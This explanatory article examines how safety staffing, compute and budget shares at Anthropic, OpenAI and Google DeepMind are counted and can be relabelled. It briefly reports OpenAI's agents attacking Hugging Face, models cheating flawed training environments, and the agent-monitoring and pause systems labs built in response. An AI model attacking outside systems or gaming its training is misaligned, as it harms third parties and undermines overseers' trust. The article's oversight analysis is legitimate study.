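The other numbers Mint reports allow a rough estimate of that growth. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206% on the year before, so revenue in the same months of 2025 was about $2.5 billion. Revenue per employee a year earlier was $1.4 million. Dividing $2.5 billion by that figure gives about 1,800 employees in September 2025. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because revenue per employee covers twelve months and the $2.5 billion covers only nine. On these figures, Anthropic's workforce at most tripled in a year. If it did nearly triple, the company would have needed to nearly triple its safety staff to keep their share constant.

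The prospectus and Amodei's November essay appeared five weeks apart and addressed different readers. thezvi thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the essay, written after the shares had gone on sale, Amodei emphasized a costly delay and the transfer of valuable staff. The two documents could both be accurate, since a company has some choice over which staff figures it publishes. Campaigners who collect only the announcements will see the figures chosen for a public worried about AI.

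No comparable figure exists yet for OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), report that it is expected to list by early 2027, and its prospectus would normally become public before then. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose filings give a headcount for the whole group.

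Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its best-known headcount is the target of about 8,000 employees that the press reported in March 2026. The target shows how fast OpenAI plans to grow, but a safety share calculated from it would include thousands of people the company hadn't yet hired.

Leaks about money have been easier to verify than leaks about staff. Before Anthropic made its filing public, Reuters published several exclusives about the company's finances and its plans for the share sale, and Saini and Wang report that the filing confirmed them. A leaked count of safety staff could not be confirmed this way unless the company also published a count.

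### Team sizes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The best-known insider figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in spring 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, and that about 16 remained. OpenAI had closed its main team for long-term safety research in May.

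Kokotajlo gave the group's size before and after people left, which an announcement of transfers does not include. By his figures, nearly half of the group had gone. He was well placed to know the first figure because he had worked with these people. The second is less certain, because someone who has left depends on former colleagues to hear who else has resigned or joined. He published no list of names, so outsiders could check his account only by asking other employees, who would each have to decide who counted as working on AGI safety.

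Three months later an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts worked in the company's safety systems unit. This is more than five times Kokotajlo's 16, but both figures could be right. He counted people concerned with the dangers of future, much more capable AI, while OpenAI counted everyone in a unit that included policy experts and also worked on the safety of existing products. Because the two figures cover different groups, they don't show that the safety workforce recovered in the autumn.

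One advantage of OpenAI's figure of 80 is that it refers to a named unit, presumably with a list of members, so the company could report it again each year. The yearly figures would stop being comparable, though, if OpenAI moved a team in or out of the unit. Dividing 80 by the planned 8,000 employees would give 1%, but this combines the unit's size in 2024 with a workforce OpenAI hoped to have later, so it does not describe the company at any one time.

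In August 2024, the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far in the current one, or about 90% in total. Without a starting number, these percentages could describe a team that grew from 16 people to about 30 or one that grew from 40 to about 76. They also don't show how many of the newcomers were hired from outside Google and how many came from elsewhere in the company.

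Some safety changes don't show up in staff numbers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company brought in tools to monitor its models for worrying behaviour. Fortune reports that the tools are meant to alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes, and to trigger an automatic pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Building the tools and answering the alerts takes staff time, but OpenAI could have made the change without reassigning anyone.

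| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 150 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Product engineers temporarily in security, reliability and privacy from April | No |
| Dozens, then more than 100 | Amodei, November 2026, as Mathur reports | Technical staff moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | No, though embedded evaluators might |
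| About 5,300 | Anthropic's prospectus, as thezvi reports | All employees at 30 September 2026 | Not directly, but the company is legally liable for material errors |
| About 30, falling to about 16 | Kokotajlo, August 2024 | People working on AGI safety at OpenAI | Only by asking other insiders |
| More than 80 | OpenAI spokesperson, November 2024 | Everyone in the safety systems unit | No |
| Growth of 39%, then 37% | Google DeepMind team leaders, August 2024 | Change in the size of their own team | No |

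### Why a number of transfers is not a number of staff

Transfers are one of several things that change the size of a safety workforce over a year. In full:

safety staff at the end = safety staff at the start + hires + transfers in − transfers out − departures

Amodei's announcement gives only the number of people transferred into safety work, and that number is approximate. Suppose a company truthfully announces in November that it has moved 100 people into safety work. By the following March, 60 of them have returned to their old teams, 50 other safety staff have resigned and the company has hired 10 new ones. Its safety workforce is then the same size as before the transfers. Companies also have more reason to publicise people joining safety work than people leaving it. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying that its spring transfers were temporary.

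The mistake is easy to make with real numbers. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March 2026, which the company disputes as too low. Adding 100 of the people who moved in November makes 219. As a share of the 5,300 employees in the prospectus, safety staff would appear to rise from 2.2% to 4.1%, and a headline could say that Anthropic had nearly doubled its commitment to safety.

Neither percentage is an estimate of Anthropic's safety share. The 119 comes from March and the 5,300 from the end of September, and the company probably hired many people in between, some of them for safety work. The 119 may also include temporary fellows, who may not be among the employees in the prospectus. Glass.ai may also have already included a few of the people who moved in November, because they were doing enough safety work before the move.

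The starting number matters most, and it is the one Anthropic has not published. The table below applies the same transfer of 100 people to three possible starting points, the second and third of which are invented.

| Safety staff before the transfer | Share of 5,300 before | Share after 100 people move in | Growth in safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 2.2% | 4.1% | 84% |
| 300 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 33% |
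| 530 | 10.0% | 11.9% | 19% |

The share rises by the same 1.9 percentage points in every row, because moving people within a company doesn't change its total headcount. From the November announcement and the prospectus together, an outsider can conclude only that Anthropic's safety share of all employees rose by about two points if 100 people moved full time from jobs outside safety and nothing else changed. An outsider can't tell whether the share started at, say, 2% or 10%.

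The same method is riskier for the spring transfers. Dividing 150 by 5,300 gives 2.8%, but Anthropic had fewer employees in April than in September, and some of the 150 went to reliability and privacy. Most of the increase had probably disappeared by the summer. Counts taken in May and August could have shown a sharp fall in safety staff when the company was only ending a temporary project on schedule.

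To calculate a safety-to-capabilities ratio from the November announcement, readers would need to know the starting size of each group. Anthropic could have said in one sentence how many people worked mainly on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards on 30 November, and how many worked on reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. It could then give the same two numbers six months later, so that readers could see whether the 100 had stayed.

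## How dissolved, merged and renamed teams change the count

When Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work in November, their daily work changed, but reorganising teams may not change what their members do. A company can close a safety team while its members continue the same projects elsewhere, or keep a team's name while its members gradually move to other work. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since late 2023, and outsiders have often learned that a team was gone but not where all its members went.

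There are three different ways to count safety staff. The team-name count covers people in teams named for safety, alignment or something similar. The role count covers everyone whose main job is safety, whichever team they are in. The FTE count adds up the working time spent on safety.

### A 30-person team, counted three ways

Suppose an invented company dissolves a team of 30 people who all worked on safety full time. Twelve leave the company, ten join product teams and keep half their time for safety, and eight join another safety team. The team-name count for these people falls from 30 to 8. The FTE count falls from 30 to 13:

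8 + (10 × 0.5) = 13

The role count falls to either 8 or 18, depending on whether safety counts as a person's main job when it takes up half their time. A critic could truthfully say that the company closed a team of 30, and the company could answer, also truthfully, that 18 of those people still do safety work there.

The company loses 17 FTEs of safety work, 12 to departures and five to product work. The team-name count doesn't distinguish between the two. If nobody had left and 22 people had joined product teams on the same half-time terms, the count would still have fallen to 8, but the company would have kept 19 FTEs.

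The result also depends heavily on how much time the ten people in product teams really keep for safety.

| Time the ten keep for safety | Team-name count | Role count | FTE count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| Half | 8 | 8 or 18 | 13 |
| One fifth | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Outsiders rarely know that fraction, and it can shrink without an announcement. If a product launch cuts the ten engineers' safety time from a half to a fifth, the company loses three more safety FTEs, but its organisation chart stays the same.

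A safety-to-capabilities ratio falls further if the ten join model-training teams instead, because a count by main job may then class them as capabilities staff. Suppose the 30 were half the alignment staff at the earlier invented firm, which had 60 alignment researchers and 540 capabilities researchers. The ratio would fall from 1:9 to 38:550, or about 1:14.5. Measured in working time, it would be 43:545, or about 1:12.7.

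### OpenAI's named teams from 2023 to early 2026

One of OpenAI's earlier changes added team names. In December 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to techyes.pages.dev's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. At least one of these teams, Preparedness, already existed. OpenAI created it in October 2023 to study severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026).

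If a count had left out trust and safety staff before the split, any who joined Safety Systems would have looked like new safety employees. A broad count would already have included them, so their move would not have changed the total.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of possible future AI far more capable than today's, lasted less than a year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and that OpenAI told Bloomberg News it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Other members had left in the preceding months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, and the company named John Schulman, a co-founder, as scientific lead for alignment. Schulman left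 for Anthropic that August.

The team-name count for Superalignment fell to zero. The role count certainly fell too, because people resigned, but Schulman's appointment suggests that alignment research continued. Outsiders have no confirmed headcount for the team on the day it closed, so they can't tell how much of the loss came from resignations and how much from dispersal. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures, but that estimate covers more than this one team.

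OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team five months later, in October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led the team and was leaving the company, said its staff were being "distributed among other teams". Fortune (2024) reports that the economic research group went to OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage didn't specify where the others were going. An economist who studies the effects of AI on jobs may do the same work under Chatterji as under Brundage, but a count based on team names would drop that person. Many counts based on role would have excluded the economist even before the move.

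This closure also makes OpenAI's November 2024 figure of more than 80 people in safety systems harder to interpret. Former members of AGI Readiness may have joined that unit a few weeks earlier, and so may people from Superalignment. If some did, part of the 80 came from safety teams that had closed, and their transfers would have looked like growth to anyone counting only the safety systems unit.

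In 2025 OpenAI moved its model behaviour team, which worked on how its models respond to people, into post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The team didn't have "safety" in its name, so the move didn't change the count of safety staff based on team names. A count based on roles could include or exclude its members. Someone who teaches a model not to encourage a user's delusions is doing safety work by Glass.ai's definition, but now belongs to a team that would fall under capabilities in most counts.

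The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the best documented and the least likely to have affected safety research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Joshua Achiam as the team's leader in September 2024, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" when the team was disbanded. Data Phoenix gives the team's size as six or seven, and it is unclear whether either report's figure includes Achiam.

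It is less clear whether these people were safety staff. According to Data Phoenix, the team helped explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. TechCrunch's article, which Ftrain quotes, described a team "designed to communicate the company's mission". A search for "alignment" in team names would have found seven safety staff in January and none in March. A narrow count would probably have found none in either month, because explaining a company's mission isn't alignment research.

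Achiam had left OpenAI by August, a few months after the reorganisation. A count taken on the day of the reorganisation would have recorded him as someone who kept his job.

### The merger and the disputed closure of summer 2026

The next reorganisation came in July 2026, when OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

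Chen explained in a memo that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo from a Wired report. In a separate statement, Chen said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

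Apart from Heidecke's departure, all three counts could stay the same after a change like this, because the teams still existed and their members could keep doing the same work. Yet critics of OpenAI would consider it one of the more important changes, because the head of the safety organisation is now also responsible for research. A staff ratio can't reflect that, and a careless count might even rise if someone saw "research and safety" in Glaese's title and included everybody who reports to her.

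In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

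The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. According to the correction to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff now have separate responsibility for cyber and biological risks. The dispute is over whether a team called Preparedness still exists around them. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) says the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads the team. He now works on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves.

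If the Financial Times is right, the team-name count may have fallen by the whole team, unless the groups that took on its members are also safety teams. If OpenAI is right, the count didn't change. Either way, the role and FTE counts probably changed very little, because The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and Scandinaro's new subject is still AI risk. Engadget's original text, which it left above the correction, referred to "staff cuts", so a reader who missed the correction would wrongly have expected all three counts to fall.

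A campaigner looking for evidence may still find the first version of the story. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states the closure as fact. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also reports the closure without the denial.

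The number of safety teams that OpenAI has closed depends on the source. The Next Web's original article lists three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. CTech adds Mission Alignment. The count falls to two if it excludes the disputed case and the team that may not have done safety work.

| Change at OpenAI | Team-name count | Role count | FTE count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety becomes three teams, December 2023 | Up, if trust and safety was outside the earlier count | Probably little change | Probably little change |
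| Superalignment closes, May 2024 | Down by the whole team | Down, at least by those who resigned | Down, by an unknown amount |
| AGI Readiness closes, October 2024 | Down, less anyone who joined another safety team | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model behaviour joins post-training, 2025 | No change | Depends on whether its work counted as safety | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment closes, February 2026 | Down by about seven | Down by seven at most, perhaps by none | Probably little change |
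| Safety teams report to research, July 2026 | No change | Heidecke's departure only | Probably little change |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Between no change and the whole team | Probably little change | Probably little change |

Most of the uncertain entries are in the columns that matter most. Journalists can learn from a single memo or source that a team has closed, but to fill in the FTE column they would need to know what each former member was doing six months later.

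### A merger at Google and a break-up at Meta

Mergers distort comparisons over time because they change the safety headcount and the total headcount at the same time. In April 2023 Google announced that it would combine DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Aschenbrenner's guess of 10 to 20 people out of more than 1,000 dates from a few weeks earlier, while McAleese's estimate of 30 is for the merged company. If any Brain researchers were already doing safety work, comparing the two estimates counts them as growth.

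The share is even more misleading than the headcount. Olson's column, as Mint reprinted it, puts DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. Thirty people out of 4,000 is 0.75%, whereas Aschenbrenner's guesses imply between 1% and 2%. The number of safety researchers appears to have risen while their share fell by a quarter or more. Some of that fall comes from adding Brain's staff to the total, and the two safety counts also used different definitions of safety work.

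Google and Meta had both scattered the members and work of their safety and responsibility teams in reorganisations before OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team in May 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. Teams with that name usually deal with fairness, privacy and harm from current products, so a narrow count would have excluded most of their members from the start and would show no loss when Meta closed the team, while a broad count might show the loss of the whole group. For the same reason, the five people McAleese counts in Meta's superintelligence alignment and safety group can't be compared with the old team.

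### Central teams and embedded staff

In Axios's summary of the debate over these reorganisations, companies say that safety work should happen throughout the business rather than in an isolated team. Critics say that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a place for it in the company's decision-making.

Embedding safety staff in development teams could address a real weakness of central teams. The Next Web's article, though mostly critical of OpenAI, concedes that a central team's warnings can go unheeded because the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models. Safety staff on the training team can object before the expensive part of training begins, while testers in a separate department may not see a model until it is nearly finished. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the summer changes on similar grounds, promising "deeper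 integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

The critics worry more about the rare occasions when someone has to say no. An embedded researcher may report to a manager who has a launch date to meet and who also decides the researcher's pay and promotion. When the work is split by subject, one person can judge a model's biological risks acceptable and another its cyber risks, while nobody is responsible for the combination. A named team also gives regulators, reporters and employees somebody to hold responsible afterwards.

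Both sides could be right, because embedding might improve hundreds of ordinary engineering decisions and still make it harder to stop a launch. An FTE count would capture some of the benefit if engineers spent more time on safety, but none of the three counts measures the power to stop a launch.

OpenAI's history doesn't fully support the critics' argument either. Superalignment was a dedicated team with famous leaders and a public promise of 20% of the company's computing power, yet PYMNTS reports that Leike struggled to get resources for it. Brundage also led a named team, and Fortune reports that he had problems over research he wanted to publish. Having a separate team evidently didn't guarantee resources or independence, but it made the failures easier to see because outsiders knew what the company had promised and to which team.

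OpenAI also dissolves teams that have nothing to do with safety. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that in November 2026 the company closed that team and moved its researchers into Chen's core research group. OpenAI said this would speed up robotics, much as it had said that integration would strengthen safety. A company that keeps merging specialist groups into its main research organisation may just prefer to work that way, so a closure alone is weak evidence of hostility to safety. If the robotics researchers were not previously counted as capabilities staff, the move could also lower the safety-to-capabilities ratio without anyone doing less safety work.

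Better evidence would come from following individuals. For each member of a dissolved team, the company could record the new job, the new manager and the share of time spent on safety after six and twelve months. If most still spent most of their time on safety after a year, the companies' account would look much stronger. The company could also record how often safety staff asked for a delay or a change before and after the reorganisation, and how often they got it. OpenAI has published neither kind of record for its closed teams.

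In August 2026, OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security protocols, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause is a partial test of the new structure, because it came only weeks after the July changes and showed that the company could still stop training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

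The attack on Hugging Face makes this a weak test, since almost any company would slow down after its own systems had broken into somebody else's. The evidence about Astra is more informative because it suggests that people inside OpenAI were still testing for dangerous capabilities and that their results still influenced decisions. But The Next Web noted that the company hadn't said who made the decision, so it could have been the safety staff or executives worried about publicity.

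Critics gained more material around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers dispute this. They told the Wall Street Journal that they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had objected internally to new model designs that might be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

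Losing three people would barely change any headcount. If colleagues concluded that objecting was dangerous, safety work could suffer much more than it would from the loss of three full-time staff, but nobody has measured that effect. OpenAI's version of events may also be the accurate one.

David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that he did so because of its culture and its unsafe approach to developing AI. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him the head of the safety department, although OpenAI had described Jain as its head of safety in August. Robinson's account also counts against the claim that integration had given safety staff enough influence, but it doesn't show that a separate team would have had more.

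Outside observers could in principle settle some of this by watching who takes part in decisions. OpenAI has run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings.

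## Whether staff shares are easier to manipulate than compute or budget shares

A reorganisation can change a staff count without changing anyone's work. The usual alternatives are the compute share, the fraction of a company's computing capacity that goes to safety work, and the budget share, the fraction of its total or research spending that does. Somebody still has to decide which computing jobs and payments count as safety, although both measures seem more objective than a headcount because computers log the jobs they run and accountants record what a company pays.

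The three shares can differ widely at the same company. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less computing than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If a safety researcher uses *k* times as much compute as a capabilities researcher, then:

compute share of research = (*k* × safety researchers) ÷ (*k* × safety researchers + capabilities researchers)

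At the invented firm with 60 alignment researchers and 540 capabilities researchers, 10% of researchers work on safety. If each alignment researcher uses a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety's share of compute is only 3.6%. The firm would meet a demand for "10% on safety" if the share were measured by headcount, but fall well short if it were measured by compute.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

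The best-known commitment of this kind was about compute. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. The pledge covered only compute secured by that month, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. It also set no schedule for using that compute over the four years.

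How much this matters depends on how fast the company's computing capacity grows. To use invented figures, suppose the capacity secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, and total capacity then doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |
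| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's supply from that capacity, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's commitment gives safety fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI could also have left most of the compute until the fourth year, in which case nobody could have proved a breach before 2027.

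In practice the dispute came much sooner. A few days after OpenAI closed the team, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received what it was promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn this, and said OpenAI had turned down its requests for GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. These sources were anonymous, but there were several, and their account fits the report that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had struggled to get resources.

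The only more precise figure is second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a New Yorker investigation found the team received 1% to 2% of compute. It is unclear from the summary whether that is a share of all OpenAI's computing or of the amount secured by July 2023. A share of all computing would be below the first-year figure in every row of the table, though the company could still have said that it planned to catch up later.

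The public learned about the shortfall from people who knew the team's work, not from any record of computing use. A compute promise to a named team at least lets some employees notice when it isn't kept. If OpenAI had promised 20% to "safety" in general, no single group would have known how much compute to expect.

### What Anthropic measured in July 2026

Three years later, on 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an actual figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what counted as safety work.

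The press often paired the 6% with 12%, but disagreed about what the 12% measured. Infobae reports that safety projects received 12% of the research computing directed by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research computing, which would not measure safety work. Most readers would understand the 12% in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* as Infobae does.

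EconoTimes says Anthropic had in mind using such figures to reserve compute for safety and to limit how much compute AI research agents can use. That fits somewhat better with EconoTimes' version, because a regulator doing both would need to know safety's share and the agents' share. This evidence is only circumstantial, and more of the coverage supports the other reading.

The popular phrase "6% to 12% for safety monitoring" is wrong. It appears in Bloomberg's report by Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News repeats it. Anthropic's overall figure for safety research was 6%, not a range. "Monitoring" also poorly describes interpretability or alignment research, and readers could confuse it with the automated monitors that check what Anthropic's agents do, which Anthropic's post discusses separately. Scripps News also gives the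 figure as a share of the company's "computing resources", but it is a share of only the computing used for research and development.

The choice of total matters as much for compute as for staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard form for companies to report how they use their compute. Its example is an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 21% for serving customers (including 2% whose results the company later trains on), and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. The remaining 7% sits idle.

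If all the non-capabilities research is safety work, that company's safety share is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety work raises the share of all compute to 8%, and leaving idle machines out of the total raises it to 8.6%. A press officer could choose among four accurate figures, the highest more than double the lowest.

OpenAI's monitoring shows how much classifiers and similar tools could affect the safety share of a company's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a system introduced in August 2026 to monitor the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to that work's computing cost. If that work took a tenth of OpenAI's computing before monitoring, monitoring it would use about 2% of the new total. Extending the system to everything would bring that to almost 17%. This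 20% is different from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, because it is an overhead on certain jobs and gives safety researchers no computing for experiments.

### A third of the research budget

The most prominent budget demand is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Ethical use is a wide category, so work on fairness or privacy could count towards the third.

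At an AI company, a budget share mostly reflects compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a chart made from Epoch AI data, shows compute as the majority of spending at Anthropic in 2025 and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A reposted chart is weak evidence for exact percentages, but it is enough for the general point. For a research budget made up only of compute and pay:

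budget share = (compute's part of the budget × safety share of compute) + (pay's part of the budget × safety share of pay)

Suppose compute makes up 80% of a research budget and pay the other 20%, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 10% of the pay. Safety's share of the budget is then 6.8%. Even if the company moved every researcher to safety without giving it more compute, that share would reach only about 25%. So a demand that safety get a third of the budget is largely a demand for compute, and a company could not meet it by hiring.

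The budget share also depends on what the company charges its own teams for computing. If it charges safety teams twice as much per GPU-hour as training teams, for example by using the price outsiders pay to rent the chips, safety's 6% of the computing becomes more than 11% of the computing budget, even though no team has gained any GPU time. Finance departments have to set internal prices somehow, and several methods are often defensible.

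Audited accounts don't solve this problem. An income statement normally gives research and development as a single total, and accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety. An auditor can confirm that a company spent the total without judging how much of it reduced AI risks. To calculate a budget share, outsiders would need the company to volunteer a safety figure and explain how it divided shared costs.

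### How cheaply a company can relabel

China's InnoCom programme was close to an experiment on research budgets. It cut the corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that qualified as high-tech. From 2008, firms with sales above 200 million yuan had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research and development to qualify, while smaller firms faced thresholds of 4% or 6%. The programme also required at least 30% of a firm's employees to have a college education and at least 10% to work in research and development.

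Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu studied the programme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, published in the American Economic Review in 2021. Using tax records, they found far more firms than expected just above the spending thresholds, and unusually few just below. Some of the firms above the thresholds had presumably done more research to qualify. To find out whether others had only changed their bookkeeping, the economists looked at administrative costs, because Chinese accounts put these under the same heading as research, which made it easy to move an expense from one to the other. Administrative costs other than research dropped sharply at the thresholds.

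For example, a firm with sales of 300 million yuan must spend 9 million on research to qualify for the lower tax rate. If it spends 6 million, it can relabel 3 million of office costs as research and qualify without doing any extra research. The economists fitted a model of firms' choices to the data and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. The rest was real, and the programme led some firms to do more research.

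The study is good evidence that companies will relabel spending to reach a threshold, even when reporting to a tax authority that can punish them. It can't show whether staff figures are easier or harder to manipulate than spending, because it estimates relabelling only for spending, not for the staff criteria. The effect may also differ in size at AI companies. The Chinese firms could cut their tax rate by ten percentage points, while an AI company that misses a campaign's target risks only criticism. But nobody currently inspects an AI company's safety figures, so relabelling them would be less risky.

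The comparison between staff and compute has to rest on reasoning about how each record is produced. To raise its safety share of researchers from 10% to 15%, the invented firm with 600 researchers would have to relabel 30 people, any of whom could tell a journalist that their work hadn't changed. Compute is more concentrated. If one training run uses 4% of a company's research compute, calling it an alignment experiment raises safety's share of compute from 6% to 10%, and perhaps only a handful of people would see the change in the records.

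However, this advantage disappears if a company reports working time instead of people. Suppose a company has 500 engineers in product and training teams and says they spend 5% of their time on safety, which adds up to 25 FTEs. If it revises the estimate to 10%, it gains another 25 FTEs without changing anyone's title or tasks. Few technology companies keep timesheets detailed enough to prove the estimate wrong, so the FTE count is the easiest of the staff measures to inflate.

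A company can also raise its safety share by shrinking the total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors would have to check both whether the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation and whether the company is using other computing that they can't see. If a company devotes 6 of its 100 units of research compute to safety and moves 25 units of capabilities work to an outside supplier that it doesn't report, its safety share rises from 6% to 8%. Replacing capabilities staff with contractors raises the safety share of staff in the same way. This works less well with a budget share, because payments to the supplier or the contractors still appear in the company's accounts.

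### Work that serves both purposes

Companies could do much of the relabelling without lying, because a lot of AI research makes models both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions closely can stop it from doing things its developers don't want, and also makes it easier to sell. When Anthropic's engineers repaired training environments that let a model cheat, they probably improved both its honesty and its coding.

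*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and co-authors, measured how far safety and capabilities overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It combined models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score across dozens of models. Many followed it closely, so a developer could improve its results on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model. Others did not, and more capable models scored worse on some tests of dangerous knowledge.

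"Safetywashing" concluded that a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Its evidence comes from test scores of models that are now old, and it doesn't show how companies divide staff or computing between safety and capabilities work. Research can still be useful when the safety scores it improves correlate highly with capability, because a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for someone asking about medicine. But a campaign that wants companies to do safety work they wouldn't otherwise do has little reason to count research they already fund for commercial reasons.

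Staff, compute and budget shares all need a rule for counting work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the rule can matter more than the measurement. Suppose 4% of a company's research compute goes to work that only improves safety and 10% to work that improves both. The company can report 4% if it excludes the mixed work, 9% if it splits it evenly, or 14% if it counts all of it.

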